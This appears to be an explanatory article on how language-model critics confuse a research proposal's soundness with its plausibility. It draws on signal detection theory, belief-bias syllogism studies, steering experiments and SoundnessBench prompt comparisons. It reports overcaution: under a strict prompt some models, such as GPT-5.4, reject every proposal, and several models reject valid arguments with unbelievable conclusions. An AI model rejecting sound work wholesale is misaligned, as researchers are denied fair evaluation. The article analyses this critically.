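# Separating soundness from plausibility when AI critiques research: prompts, rubrics and reviewer panels

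## Soundness, plausibility and the two ways a critic can be wrong

An AI critic of research is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) asked to find fault with a research idea. It may return a list of objections, a set of scores or a verdict to accept or reject. Scientific conferences now set rules for how their reviewers may use such models. Builders of autonomous research agents, which propose hypotheses and run the experiments themselves, could also use a critic to screen proposals before anyone pays for the computing. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoundnessBench* that without this screening, the agents may just produce badly designed studies faster.

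Such a critic can reject a good proposal because its claim sounds unlikely, or accept a bad one because its claim sounds right. In both cases, it judges the claim without checking the reasoning or the tests.

Suppose a researcher claims in a proposal that training a language model on text with its sentences in reverse order makes the model plan further ahead. To test this, the researcher will train one model on reversed text and another on ordinary text, then compare their scores on a planning benchmark, a fixed set of problems that require working out several steps in advance. The reversed-text model will get twice as much training text as the other.

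Suppose two reviewers read a plan to compare two models trained on text in different orders. One raises a plausibility objection by writing, "This is unlikely to work." The other raises a soundness objection by pointing out that the reversed-order model is trained on more text, which could explain a better score. The author can fix the unequal amounts of text by changing one line of the plan, but somebody has to run the experiment to answer the plausibility objection, because no change to the plan would answer it.

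### What the words mean

Reviewers call an idea sound when its reasoning and proposed tests could support its conclusion. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) asks its reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported, its methods suit the question and its experiments are well designed. It separates soundness from impact, so a modest paper can be fully sound, and an exciting one must meet the same standard. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to proposals that have no results yet. They ask whether the planned experiments can test the hypothesis, and they leave out novelty, presentation and whether the hypothesis will prove correct. The flaws they have in mind include improper baselines, metrics that do not match the claim, and data leakage, where test material gets into the training data. The disadvantaged ordinary model in the invented proposal is an improper baseline.

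ICML's *Review Form* notes that an experiment can fail to support a claim because of its design or its outcome. A proposal contains only the design. The part of soundness that a critic can judge from the proposal itself is internal validity, which is whether the conclusion would follow if the premises held and the tests came out as hoped. Suppose the reversed-order model wins. That would not show that reversing the sentences helped, because the extra text would explain the win just as well. Judging whether the benchmark really measures planning, however, requires evidence from outside the proposal.

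Prior plausibility is how likely an idea seems, given what people already believe, before anyone examines its argument and evidence. Novelty is whether the idea adds something new. ICML calls this originality and defines it broadly enough to include fresh insight from evaluating existing methods. Novel ideas often have low prior plausibility because there is little precedent to make them seem likely, so a critic that marks down whatever seems improbable will probably mark down many novel ideas too.

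Logicians and reviewers use "sound" differently. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and it is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The article gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because its premises are false. A sound argument in the logician's sense always has a true conclusion, whereas a proposal that a reviewer calls sound may well test a hypothesis that turns out false, and finding that out is often the reason for running the test. In research as in logic, a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The unequal training text, for instance, does not change how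 likely the claim about reversed sentences is.

### Why plausibility still counts

The remark "this is unlikely to work" still has value, because plausibility is evidence about whether an idea is true. Suppose a reader gives the reversed-sentence claim a 10% chance, and that, with equal training text, the reversed-order model would win 80% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 such claims, 10 are true and yield 8 wins, while 90 are false and yield 4.5. A win therefore raises the probability to 8 in 12.5, or 64%. For a reader who started at 50%, the same win would raise it to 94%.

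Suppose the extra text is put back and produces a win 60% of the time even when the claim is false. If the 80% stays the same for simplicity, the same win raises the first reader's confidence from 10% to only 13%, and the second's from 50% to 57%.

These numbers are made up, but the structure is general. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Plausibility sets the starting odds, and the design of the test determines the ratio, which is 16 to 1 with equal text and 4 to 3 without. If a critic lowers its soundness score because the claim looks unlikely, a reader who then applies their own doubts counts the same doubt twice. Readers also start from different odds, and all of them can use a score for the design alone. So the aim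 is to report plausibility on its own line and let a funder or supervisor decide how much weight to give it.

People with scientific training find it hard to separate soundness from plausibility. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups judged research reports that agreed with their prior beliefs to be of higher quality than reports that disagreed. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 participants what they expected a study to find before they read it, and those who had expected its result rated its methodology higher. *Publication Prejudices* has the cleanest comparison, because its 75 journal reviewers refereed manuscripts that described identical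 procedures but differed in their results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical views.

These reviewers have a partial defence. A surprising result is some evidence that something went wrong in the laboratory, perhaps something the manuscript doesn't mention, so a reader may reasonably trust the study a little less. But this defence doesn't apply to a proposal, which has no results yet. A critic can't judge whether the two models get the same amount of text by how far-fetched the reversed-sentence claim seems.

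### Counting the two errors

A critic can be wrong by rejecting a sound idea, which is a false dismissal, or by approving an unsound one, which is a false acceptance. The literature has no settled names for these errors. Ho and colleagues treat "high soundness" as the positive answer, so their "false positive" is a false acceptance, but an author who treats "flaw found" as the positive answer would call the same mistake a false negative. Both errors are common. In tests by Ho and colleagues, models approved 74.0% of unsound proposals under an ordinary prompt and recognised only 36.2% of sound proposals under a strict prompt.

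The standard tool for analysing such a pair of rates is signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an observer who must say on each trial whether a signal is present. The observer answers yes when the evidence on that trial exceeds a threshold. For a critic of research, the signal is a flaw that makes the idea unsound, and "yes" means "reject". The hit rate, H, is the share of unsound ideas that the critic rejects. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of sound ideas that it rejects, or the rate of false dismissal. The rate of false acceptance is 1 − H.

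Two quantities come out of these rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99. Picture two bell curves along a scale of "evidence of a flaw", one for sound ideas and one, further to the right, for unsound ideas. Discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in units of the curves' spread. At zero the critic cannot tell the two kinds of idea apart. The criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means that the critic needs little evidence before it rejects, and a positive c means that it needs a lot. (Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses this reading.)

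Suppose now that two critics each read 100 unsound ideas and 100 sound ones.

| | Strict critic | Lenient critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound ideas rejected | 84 | 50 |
| Sound ideas rejected (false dismissals) | 50 | 16 |
| Unsound ideas approved (false acceptances) | 16 | 50 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 134 (67%) | 134 (67%) |
| d′ | 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 | 0 − (−0.99) = 0.99 |
| c | −½ (0.99 + 0) ≈ −0.5 | −½ (0 − 0.99) ≈ +0.5 |

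The strict critic rejects half of the good ideas and the lenient one accepts half of the bad ones, but they are equally accurate and equally able to tell sound ideas from unsound ones. They differ only in how much evidence of a flaw they need before rejecting an idea.

Accuracy doesn't show this, and it also depends on how many of the ideas are unsound. If only 10 ideas in 100 were unsound, the strict critic would be right about 53% of the time and the lenient one about 81%. If 90 were unsound, the strict critic would be right about 81% of the time and the lenient one about 53%. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the difference between them and the share of correct answers all mix sensitivity with bias.

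Two real models form such a pair. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how language models decide whether to act, and one of their tests was a benchmark on when to call an external software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of a model's accuracy on cases that need the tool and its accuracy on cases that don't) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. "Yes" meant "act" in that study and means "reject" here, but the same arithmetic applies.

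### The test for any design

Any method of improving an AI critic should therefore be tested for whether it helps the critic tell sound research from flawed research (discrimination) or only makes it more or less willing to object (the criterion). An instruction to "be rigorous" may reduce false acceptances, and an instruction to "be charitable" may reduce false dismissals, but if the other error grows to match, the critic is no better at finding flaws than it was. A study that counts only one of the two errors can't show whether discrimination improved.

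Research on human judges gives some reason to suspect that instructions can change how readily a judge reaches a verdict without making the judge more accurate. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Language models can shift in the same way. Dong and colleagues made models more willing to act by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. On the tool-calling benchmark, Mistral-24B went from calling the tool on 37% of examples to 55%, and its criterion fell from +0.39 to −0.13, but its accuracy dropped by about three percentage points.

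Moving the criterion can still be worthwhile, since one error may be worse than the other. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists learned to go through all their images with a liberal criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one. But moving the criterion is a choice about which mistakes to tolerate, and a paper should not present it as a gain in skill.

The formulas break down for a critic that rejects all 200 ideas, because H and FA both equal 1 and z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each group's rejection count and 1 to its idea count, which correctly gives this critic a d′ of zero and a c of about −2.6. The criterion can also reflect a preference for one answer word. When Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "no" meant "act", they found that a preference for answering "no" accounted for most of the apparent caution of four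 of the 16 models they tested this way. Asking a critic both "is this sound?" and "is this flawed?" would expose the same preference.

d′ is independent of the threshold only if both bell curves have the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small language models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. Raising the temperature, the setting that governs how randomly a model picks its words, changed sensitivity too, although it had seemed likely to move only the criterion. These results may not carry over to research critique, but if they do, a critic could seem much better at telling sound ideas from unsound ones when only its threshold has moved. Suppose the evidence for unsound ideas spreads about 1.7 times as widely as the evidence for sound ones, which is within the range Cacioli measured. A critic that rejects 84% of unsound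 ideas and 50% of sound ones then has a d′ of about 1.0. If its threshold rises until it rejects only 16% of sound ideas, it still rejects about 66% of unsound ones, and its d′ becomes 1.4.

It is safer to ask the critic for a graded rating than for a yes or no. An experimenter can then plot hits against false alarms at every threshold, and the area under that curve does not depend on where the critic sets its own threshold. The area equals the chance that the critic, shown one sound idea and one unsound idea, would pick out the unsound one. When an experiment gives only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each prompt, a small rise in d′ that comes with a large shift in c is weak evidence of better discrimination.

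## Logic puzzles with believable and unbelievable conclusions

To test whether a judge confuses validity with plausibility, an experimenter has to vary the two separately. This is hard with research proposals, because experts may disagree about which ones are sound, but easy with syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories with a word such as "all", "some" or "no", and its form alone determines whether it is valid. The experimenter can therefore take a valid or an invalid form and choose categories that make its conclusion believable or unbelievable.

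Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, wrote arguments of all four kinds. With "cheap" in place of "inexpensive", one of their sets reads:

| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
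| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The invalid argument with the believable conclusion fails because its premises leave open the possibility that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette.

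The percentages cover four topics, including cigarettes, and come from 24 undergraduates who each judged one argument of each kind inside a short prose passage. They were instructed to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Psychologists call this belief bias, and language model researchers usually call it a content effect. Earlier studies had reported it with weaker controls, and most later experiments copied the crossed 1983 design.

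When the conclusion was believable, the students rejected 8% of both valid and invalid arguments. If an invalid argument counts as the flaw to catch, this gives a signal-detection d′ of zero and a c of +1.4. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they rejected 54% of the valid arguments and 92% of the invalid ones, for a d′ of 1.3 and a c of about −0.75. So they seemed both stricter and better at logic when they found the conclusion unbelievable. For decades most theories of belief bias tried to explain the better logic, but it may not be real. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants who had rated their confidence in each verdict. It found that believability did not generally change how well people told valid from invalid arguments, although its effect varied with reasoning ability. Believability mainly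 changed how readily they accepted an argument of either kind.

### Ten language models on the crossed design

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that language models, like people, would accept arguments with believable conclusions too easily and dismiss those with unbelievable ones. The fullest test is by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They filled each of the 64 possible pairs of premises with ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once to reach a true conclusion and once to reach a false one, which made 1,280 syllogisms. They gave a held-out 30% of these to ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, asking first for a one-word answer and then for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

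They define the content effect as the average of two differences. For valid arguments, they subtract the accuracy on implausible conclusions from the accuracy on plausible ones, and for invalid arguments they do the reverse. A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it fully determines the verdict. The two right-hand columns of the table below restate their accuracies for one-word answers as error rates. The number after the hyphen in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

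| Model | Content effect, one-word answer | Content effect, step by step | Valid arguments rejected: plausible / implausible conclusion | Invalid arguments accepted: implausible / plausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 0% / 71% | 7% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 8% / 68% | 1% / 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0% / 39% | 2% / 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 7% / 36% | 13% / 23% |
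| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 1% / 30% | 5% / 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 3% / 39% | 3% / 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 4% / 10% | 8% / 14% |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 0% / 28% | 17% / 32% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 0% / 16% | 14% / 23% |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 1% / 25% | 6% / 18% |

All ten models had a content effect when they answered in one word. In nine of them, plausibility mattered more for valid arguments than for invalid ones, and in Qwen3-32B it mattered equally for both. For the undergraduates of 1983, believability mattered more for invalid arguments, changing acceptance by 84 percentage points, compared with 46 for valid ones. So the students' bias led mostly to accepting invalid arguments, while the models' bias led more to rejecting valid ones. The comparison is rough because the students saw only one invalid form, a rather tempting one, while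 the models saw dozens, many of them probably easy to reject.

The bias also lowers Qwen2.5-32B's measured ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. With a standard correction for its zero count, the model has a d′ of about 2.9 for plausible conclusions and 2.2 for implausible ones, while its criterion drops from +1.0 to −0.9. Averaging its error rates over both kinds of conclusion gives a d′ of only 1.8, lower than for either kind alone. A critic whose threshold shifts with plausibility therefore looks worse at logic than it is. Making it stricter or more lenient overall would not help, because it is already too lenient with plausible claims and too strict with implausible ones.

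### Validity and plausibility inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the models' activations. They recorded each model's activations just before each verdict, then subtracted the average for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. This gave them a direction that represents validity in that model. They found a plausibility direction in the same way, using single statements such as "all evergreens are pines" that the model had to call true or false. Each direction can serve as a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Adding or subtracting the validity vector in the later layers flipped almost every verdict on validity, and the plausibility vector did the same for verdicts on truth. Neither vector had much effect in the early layers.

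The two directions were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between about 0.5 and 0.6 in the two models that the paper examines most closely. To check whether any two yes-or-no tasks would give similar directions, the researchers built vectors for two other tasks, judging whether a request was harmless and judging whether one word named a broader category than another. The cosine similarity between these vectors and the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

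They then added the plausibility vector while the models were judging validity, always pushing against the verdict the model would otherwise have given. In some late layers this flipped most of the verdicts, and the validity vector flipped verdicts about truth in the same way. In nine of the ten models, a vector from the other task flipped more than three-quarters of the answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half in the best layers. This shows that a push along the plausibility direction can change a verdict on validity, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. "Valid" and "true" also both endorse an assertion, unlike "harmless" and "broader category", so part of what the vectors share may be a general direction for agreeing.

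Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, though, the content effect was about 0.06 higher (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10) for each 0.1 increase in similarity between the two directions. At any given similarity, one-word answers added another 0.19. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect without making the directions less similar, and Bertolazzi and colleagues do not explain why. A possible reason is that the activations for "valid" and "invalid" lie further apart after reasoning, leaving fewer borderline cases in which a small influence from plausibility could change the answer.

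The researchers conjecture that models represent validity and plausibility so similarly because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, and so true conclusions. Plausibility would then be a good guide to validity almost everywhere except in logic tests.

Finally, they tried to remove the bias with a debiasing vector, made by subtracting the average activations during plausibility judgments from those during validity judgments. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Those figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% where logic and plausibility conflict, and fell from 99% to about 86% where they agree. The result for Qwen3-14B looks much better, with the content effect down from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy up from 86.5% to 96.7%. However,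 the paper's main results list the same accuracy, 96.70%, for this model when it reasons step by step without the vector, so the number may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer by comparing results across layers, which may make the vector look more effective than it is.

### Step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore belief

Most users of an AI critic can't add vectors to its activations, but they can change its prompt. In the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models and brought it close to zero in five. It also raised accuracy to at least 89% in every model. With two other wordings of the request, Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered without reasoning first.

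*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, February 2026) reports less encouraging results for six open models. It scores each model by multiplying its accuracy by 1 minus the accuracy gap between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average score only from 58.1 to 72.0, and Mistral-7B's score from 30.2 to 34.3. For Qwen3-14B, which both studies tested, the score rose from 72 to 83, whereas the earlier study's results, converted to the same measure, show a rise from about 68 to 97. The two studies agree better on the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 44 to 76 in one study and from 51 to 82 in the other. They used different arguments and prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

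Reasoning can fail to help if it is used only to defend a verdict already based on plausibility. Evans and colleagues asked participants to explain their answers, and judged that some explanations were rationalisations while others were real attempts to get from the premises to the conclusion. Those who really did reason still showed a small belief bias. Maraia and colleagues suspect that language models can take the same shortcuts in their written reasoning as in their answers.

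The amount of reasoning matters too. Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, wrote 5,000 valid Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions all contradict common beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano accepted 98.8% of them at medium reasoning effort but only 69.2% at the lowest setting. Qwen3-32B, however, accepted more than 99% with or without its extended thinking mode. Among the other models, GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7%, GPT-4o 79.5%, GPT-4-turbo 59.5%, and Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, only 7.2%. A Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b-instruct3, accepted 11.1%, while a later version accepted 84.7%.

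These scores measure only how often a model rejects valid arguments. The right answer is always "yes", so a model that approved every argument would score 100%. The scores also don't show that Claude 3 Opus was reacting to strange conclusions, since a model that said "no" to nearly everything would do just as badly. On another set of over 300 syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict, Claude 3 Opus scored 61.1%.

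The same weakness affects the most direct test of telling a model to ignore believability. Nguyen and colleagues retested GPT-4o on 100 arguments it had wrongly rejected, using several prompts. It accepted 5% of them with the original prompt, 76% with a prompt that warned of a possible conflict with belief and asked for strict attention to logic, and 87% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. But it also accepted 65% with a polite version of the original prompt. Politeness gives no guidance about logic, so much of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to say "yes". To check this, the researchers would have needed to try the same prompts on invalid arguments with believable conclusions and see whether GPT-4o began to accept those too.

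Instructions alone do not stop people from answering according to belief. Participants in the 1983 study did so even though they were told to judge only what followed from the premises, and *When fast logic meets slow belief*, a later study, also reports belief-based answers despite explicit instructions to reason logically. For language models, the evidence favours having the model reason at length over telling it to disregard belief. This evidence comes mostly from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and from closed models released in 2025 or earlier.

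### Hiding the content

A more drastic remedy is to hide what the argument is about. In 2026 the organisers of SemEval, a yearly competition in language processing, set a task with 960 syllogisms balanced over the four kinds. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), they divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect, so a biased system lost points even if it was often right. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only translates the sentences into logical formulas. A theorem prover, which applies the rules of logic mechanically, then decides whether the conclusion follows. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing each argument to its structure before judging it also cuts the content effect substantially.

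Maraia and colleagues do something similar inside the model. They pair each syllogism about real things, such as roses and flowers, with a copy about X and Y, and train a small network to predict the copy's activations from the original's. They then blend the prediction into the model's processing. This raised their average bias-penalised score from 58.1 to 97.0. Some of the gain probably has little to do with plausibility, because the network learned from examples labelled valid or invalid, and the steered models did better than the unsteered models did on the X-and-Y versions. Stronger steering also made the models worse at factual questions.

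A research proposal can't be treated like this. The plan to test whether reversing sentences makes a language model plan further ahead shows why. If letters replace its subject matter, model A gets twice as much text as model B, and the researcher compares their scores on test T. A critic can still see the unequal amounts of text, but can no longer ask whether T measures planning, or whether the difference in scores is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model. The plan depends on both being true, and may state neither. The critic has to fill in such premises from its knowledge of the field, which it also uses to judge whether the claim is likely.

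Research arguments also rarely prove their conclusions. They make a conclusion reasonable until somebody finds an exception, which logicians call defeasible reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) tests language models on this by giving them new evidence against a belief they had been led to form. The models held on to the earlier belief too strongly in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, although an extended thinking mode suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Even in this benchmark, rules determine how much each piece of evidence should count. With real proposals, an experimenter could still cross sound and flawed designs with likely and unlikely claims, but experts would first have to agree on which designs are sound.

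## Strict and lenient prompts on 1,099 research proposals

Ho and colleagues released SoundnessBench in May 2026. They built it from submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, and used those reviews as the source of expert agreement. The benchmark measures both kinds of error on realistic proposals, and how they change when the same models get a stricter prompt. Unlike the syllogism experiments, it does not vary the quality of the design and the likelihood of the claim independently, so it can't show directly whether plausibility sways a critic.

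### From papers to proposals

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 and their 137,940 reviews. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately from their overall rating, on a scale that goes up to 4. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labelled a paper sound if its mean soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped those in between. Real screening includes these borderline papers, so it is probably harder than this test.

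Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper into a proposal with a hypothesis, planned experiments and known limitations. Its instructions were to stay close to the paper's wording, leave out all results and avoid phrases such as "we show" in the hypothesis. To catch invented claims, GPT-5.4 split each proposal into factual claims, a search program found the most relevant passages of the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked whether they supported each claim. About a third of the proposals failed because fewer than 70% of their claims had support. The final set has 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

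One unsound proposal, with a mean score of 1.0, claims that neural networks would generate better images if their units output the absolute value of their input. The proposed experiment uses a single dataset of handwritten digits, and the generated images would be compared by eye.

### The two prompts

The standard prompt tells the model to act as an expert researcher and peer reviewer, and gives it only the hypothesis and the experiments. The model must choose "low" if the hypothesis is vague or trivial, the experiments lack controls or baselines, the metrics are weak, or the method has fundamental flaws. It must choose "high" if the hypothesis is clear and meaningful and the experiments are rigorous. It must reason step by step before choosing, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The prompt also describes the two options as weak and strong "scientific contribution", which mixes soundness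 with importance, so a good test of a trivial hypothesis could be rated "low".

The strict prompt, which Ho and colleagues call aggressive, tells the model to act as a strict area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees other reviewers. The model should default to "low" unless the plan clearly demonstrates rigour, and prefer "low" whenever information is incomplete or ambiguous. A proposal condensed from a full paper nearly always leaves something out, so a model that followed this instruction literally could rate every proposal "low".

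Under the standard prompt, the 12 models on average accepted 74.0% of unsound proposals and recognised 91.8% of sound ones. Under the strict prompt, they accepted 19.9% and recognised about 36%. The paper does not report d′ or c, so the values in this table and all later ones are calculated from its published rates using the formulas given earlier. Each pair of percentages gives false acceptances first and false dismissals second.

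| Model | Standard prompt: errors | d′ | c | Strict prompt: errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0% / 0.6% | 0.46 | 2.28 | 60.7% / 23.9% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 86.2% / 15.4% | −0.07 | 1.05 | 49.8% / 54.2% | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.4% / 7.5% | 0.72 | 1.08 | 16.2% / 67.6% | 0.53 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4% / 9.4% | 0.69 | 0.97 | 4.4% / 83.2% | 0.74 | −1.33 |
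| GPT-4o | 94.5% / 1.1% | 0.69 | 1.94 | 12.9% / 75.0% | 0.46 | −0.90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% / 23.4% | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.0% / 99.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% / 25.4% | 1.04 | 0.14 | 0.0% / 100.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% / 1.6% | 1.06 | 1.62 | 26.6% / 44.9% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% / 1.9% | 1.22 | 1.46 | 23.6% / 39.6% | 0.98 | −0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% / 3.9% | 1.12 | 1.20 | 10.9% / 64.1% | 0.87 | −0.80 |
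| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% / 5.2% | 1.30 | 0.98 | 5.6% / 81.2% | 0.70 | −1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% / 2.8% | 1.33 | 1.24 | 27.8% / 33.6% | 1.01 | −0.08 |

The strict prompt made every model more likely to reject proposals, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 had the fewest false acceptances under the standard prompt, but under the strict one it rejected every proposal. Its strict verdicts therefore can't distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones, so the table has dashes for it and for GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected nearly everything. Under the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 made false acceptances and false rejections at almost equal rates.

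### A higher score without better discrimination

The strict prompt moved the average threshold a long way and, if anything, made discrimination worse. Calculated from the mean rates, the threshold (c) fell from about 1.02 under the standard prompt to −0.60 under the strict one, and discrimination (d′) fell from about 0.75 to 0.49. Among the ten models that still accepted a measurable share of proposals, d′ fell clearly in seven and hardly changed in three.

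Opus 4.6 looks like an exception on the paper's summary score, macro F1, which rose from 60.5 to 68.6. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, sound and unsound proposals. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For the unsound class, precision is the share of the model's rejections that are correct, and recall is the share of unsound proposals that it rejects.

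Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 rejected about 147 proposals, of which 129 were unsound. Its precision was 88%, its recall was only 28%, and its F1 for unsound proposals was 43. Under the strict prompt, it rejected about 546, of which 331 were unsound. Precision fell to 61%, recall rose to 72%, and F1 rose to 66. The F1 for sound proposals fell only from 78 to 71, so the average of the two F1 scores rose. But the number of correct verdicts barely changed, from about 752 to about 757 out of 1,099, because Opus 4.6 correctly rejected about 202 more unsound proposals and wrongly rejected about 197 more sound ones. Its d′ fell from 1.33 to 1.01.

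Macro F1 penalizes a critic that is too strict or too lenient, which is reasonable if rejecting a sound proposal and accepting an unsound one matter about equally. But a critic can raise its macro F1 just by moving its threshold towards the middle.

### How far to trust the d′ values

Averaging rates across models with different thresholds lowers d′, just as averaging over plausible and implausible conclusions did for Qwen2.5-32B on the syllogisms. Under the standard prompt, the 12 separate d′ values average 0.86, while the d′ calculated from the mean rates is 0.75. For the ten models with usable rates under both prompts, the average of the separate values falls from 0.85 to 0.64.

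The assumption that evidence about sound and unsound proposals is equally spread out matters more. If the evidence about unsound proposals spreads 1.28 times as widely for Opus 4.6, then a single pair of bell curves with a moving threshold reproduces its results under both prompts exactly, and its discrimination did not change. For the other nine models, the necessary ratio is between 0.98 and 1.31, which is unremarkable given the unequal spreads that Cacioli found on factual questions. If the true ratios were higher than these, the strict prompt would have slightly improved discrimination.

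Ho and colleagues write on their project page that the strict prompt "does not improve discrimination". The rates are consistent with that claim, but two points per model are not enough to prove it, let alone to prove that strictness does harm. Combining the verdicts with the confidence ratings that both prompts call for would allow a full curve for each model, which could help settle the question.

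Unequal spread also affects comparisons between models. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 has a higher d′ than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 has the higher macro F1, 69.7. The curve that fits both of Opus 4.6's results implies that it would reject about 66% of unsound proposals if it rejected as many sound ones as GPT-5.4 does, which is close to GPT-5.4's 64.6%. The two models may be equally good at telling sound proposals from unsound ones but have different thresholds for rejecting them.

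### Looking up the literature first

A critic might do better if it could check a proposal against earlier work. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. A language model lists the methods in a research idea and writes a search query for each. The system retrieves passages from a database of papers, collects the papers that those passages cite, and summarises what they did and found. The model then reports the evidence for and against each method and suggests improvements. A separate module compares the idea with earlier papers to judge what it contributes.

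ScholarEval's feedback seems useful. In a blind study, 18 experts submitted their own ideas and made 46 evaluations. They rated its usefulness at 7.8 on average, compared with 6.6 for OpenAI's Deep Research, a general-purpose search agent. ScholarEval also covered more of the points in expert-validated reviews of 117 ideas than any of the alternatives. But this measure counts only the reviewers' points that a system covers, so inventing objections to a sound idea doesn't lower the score.

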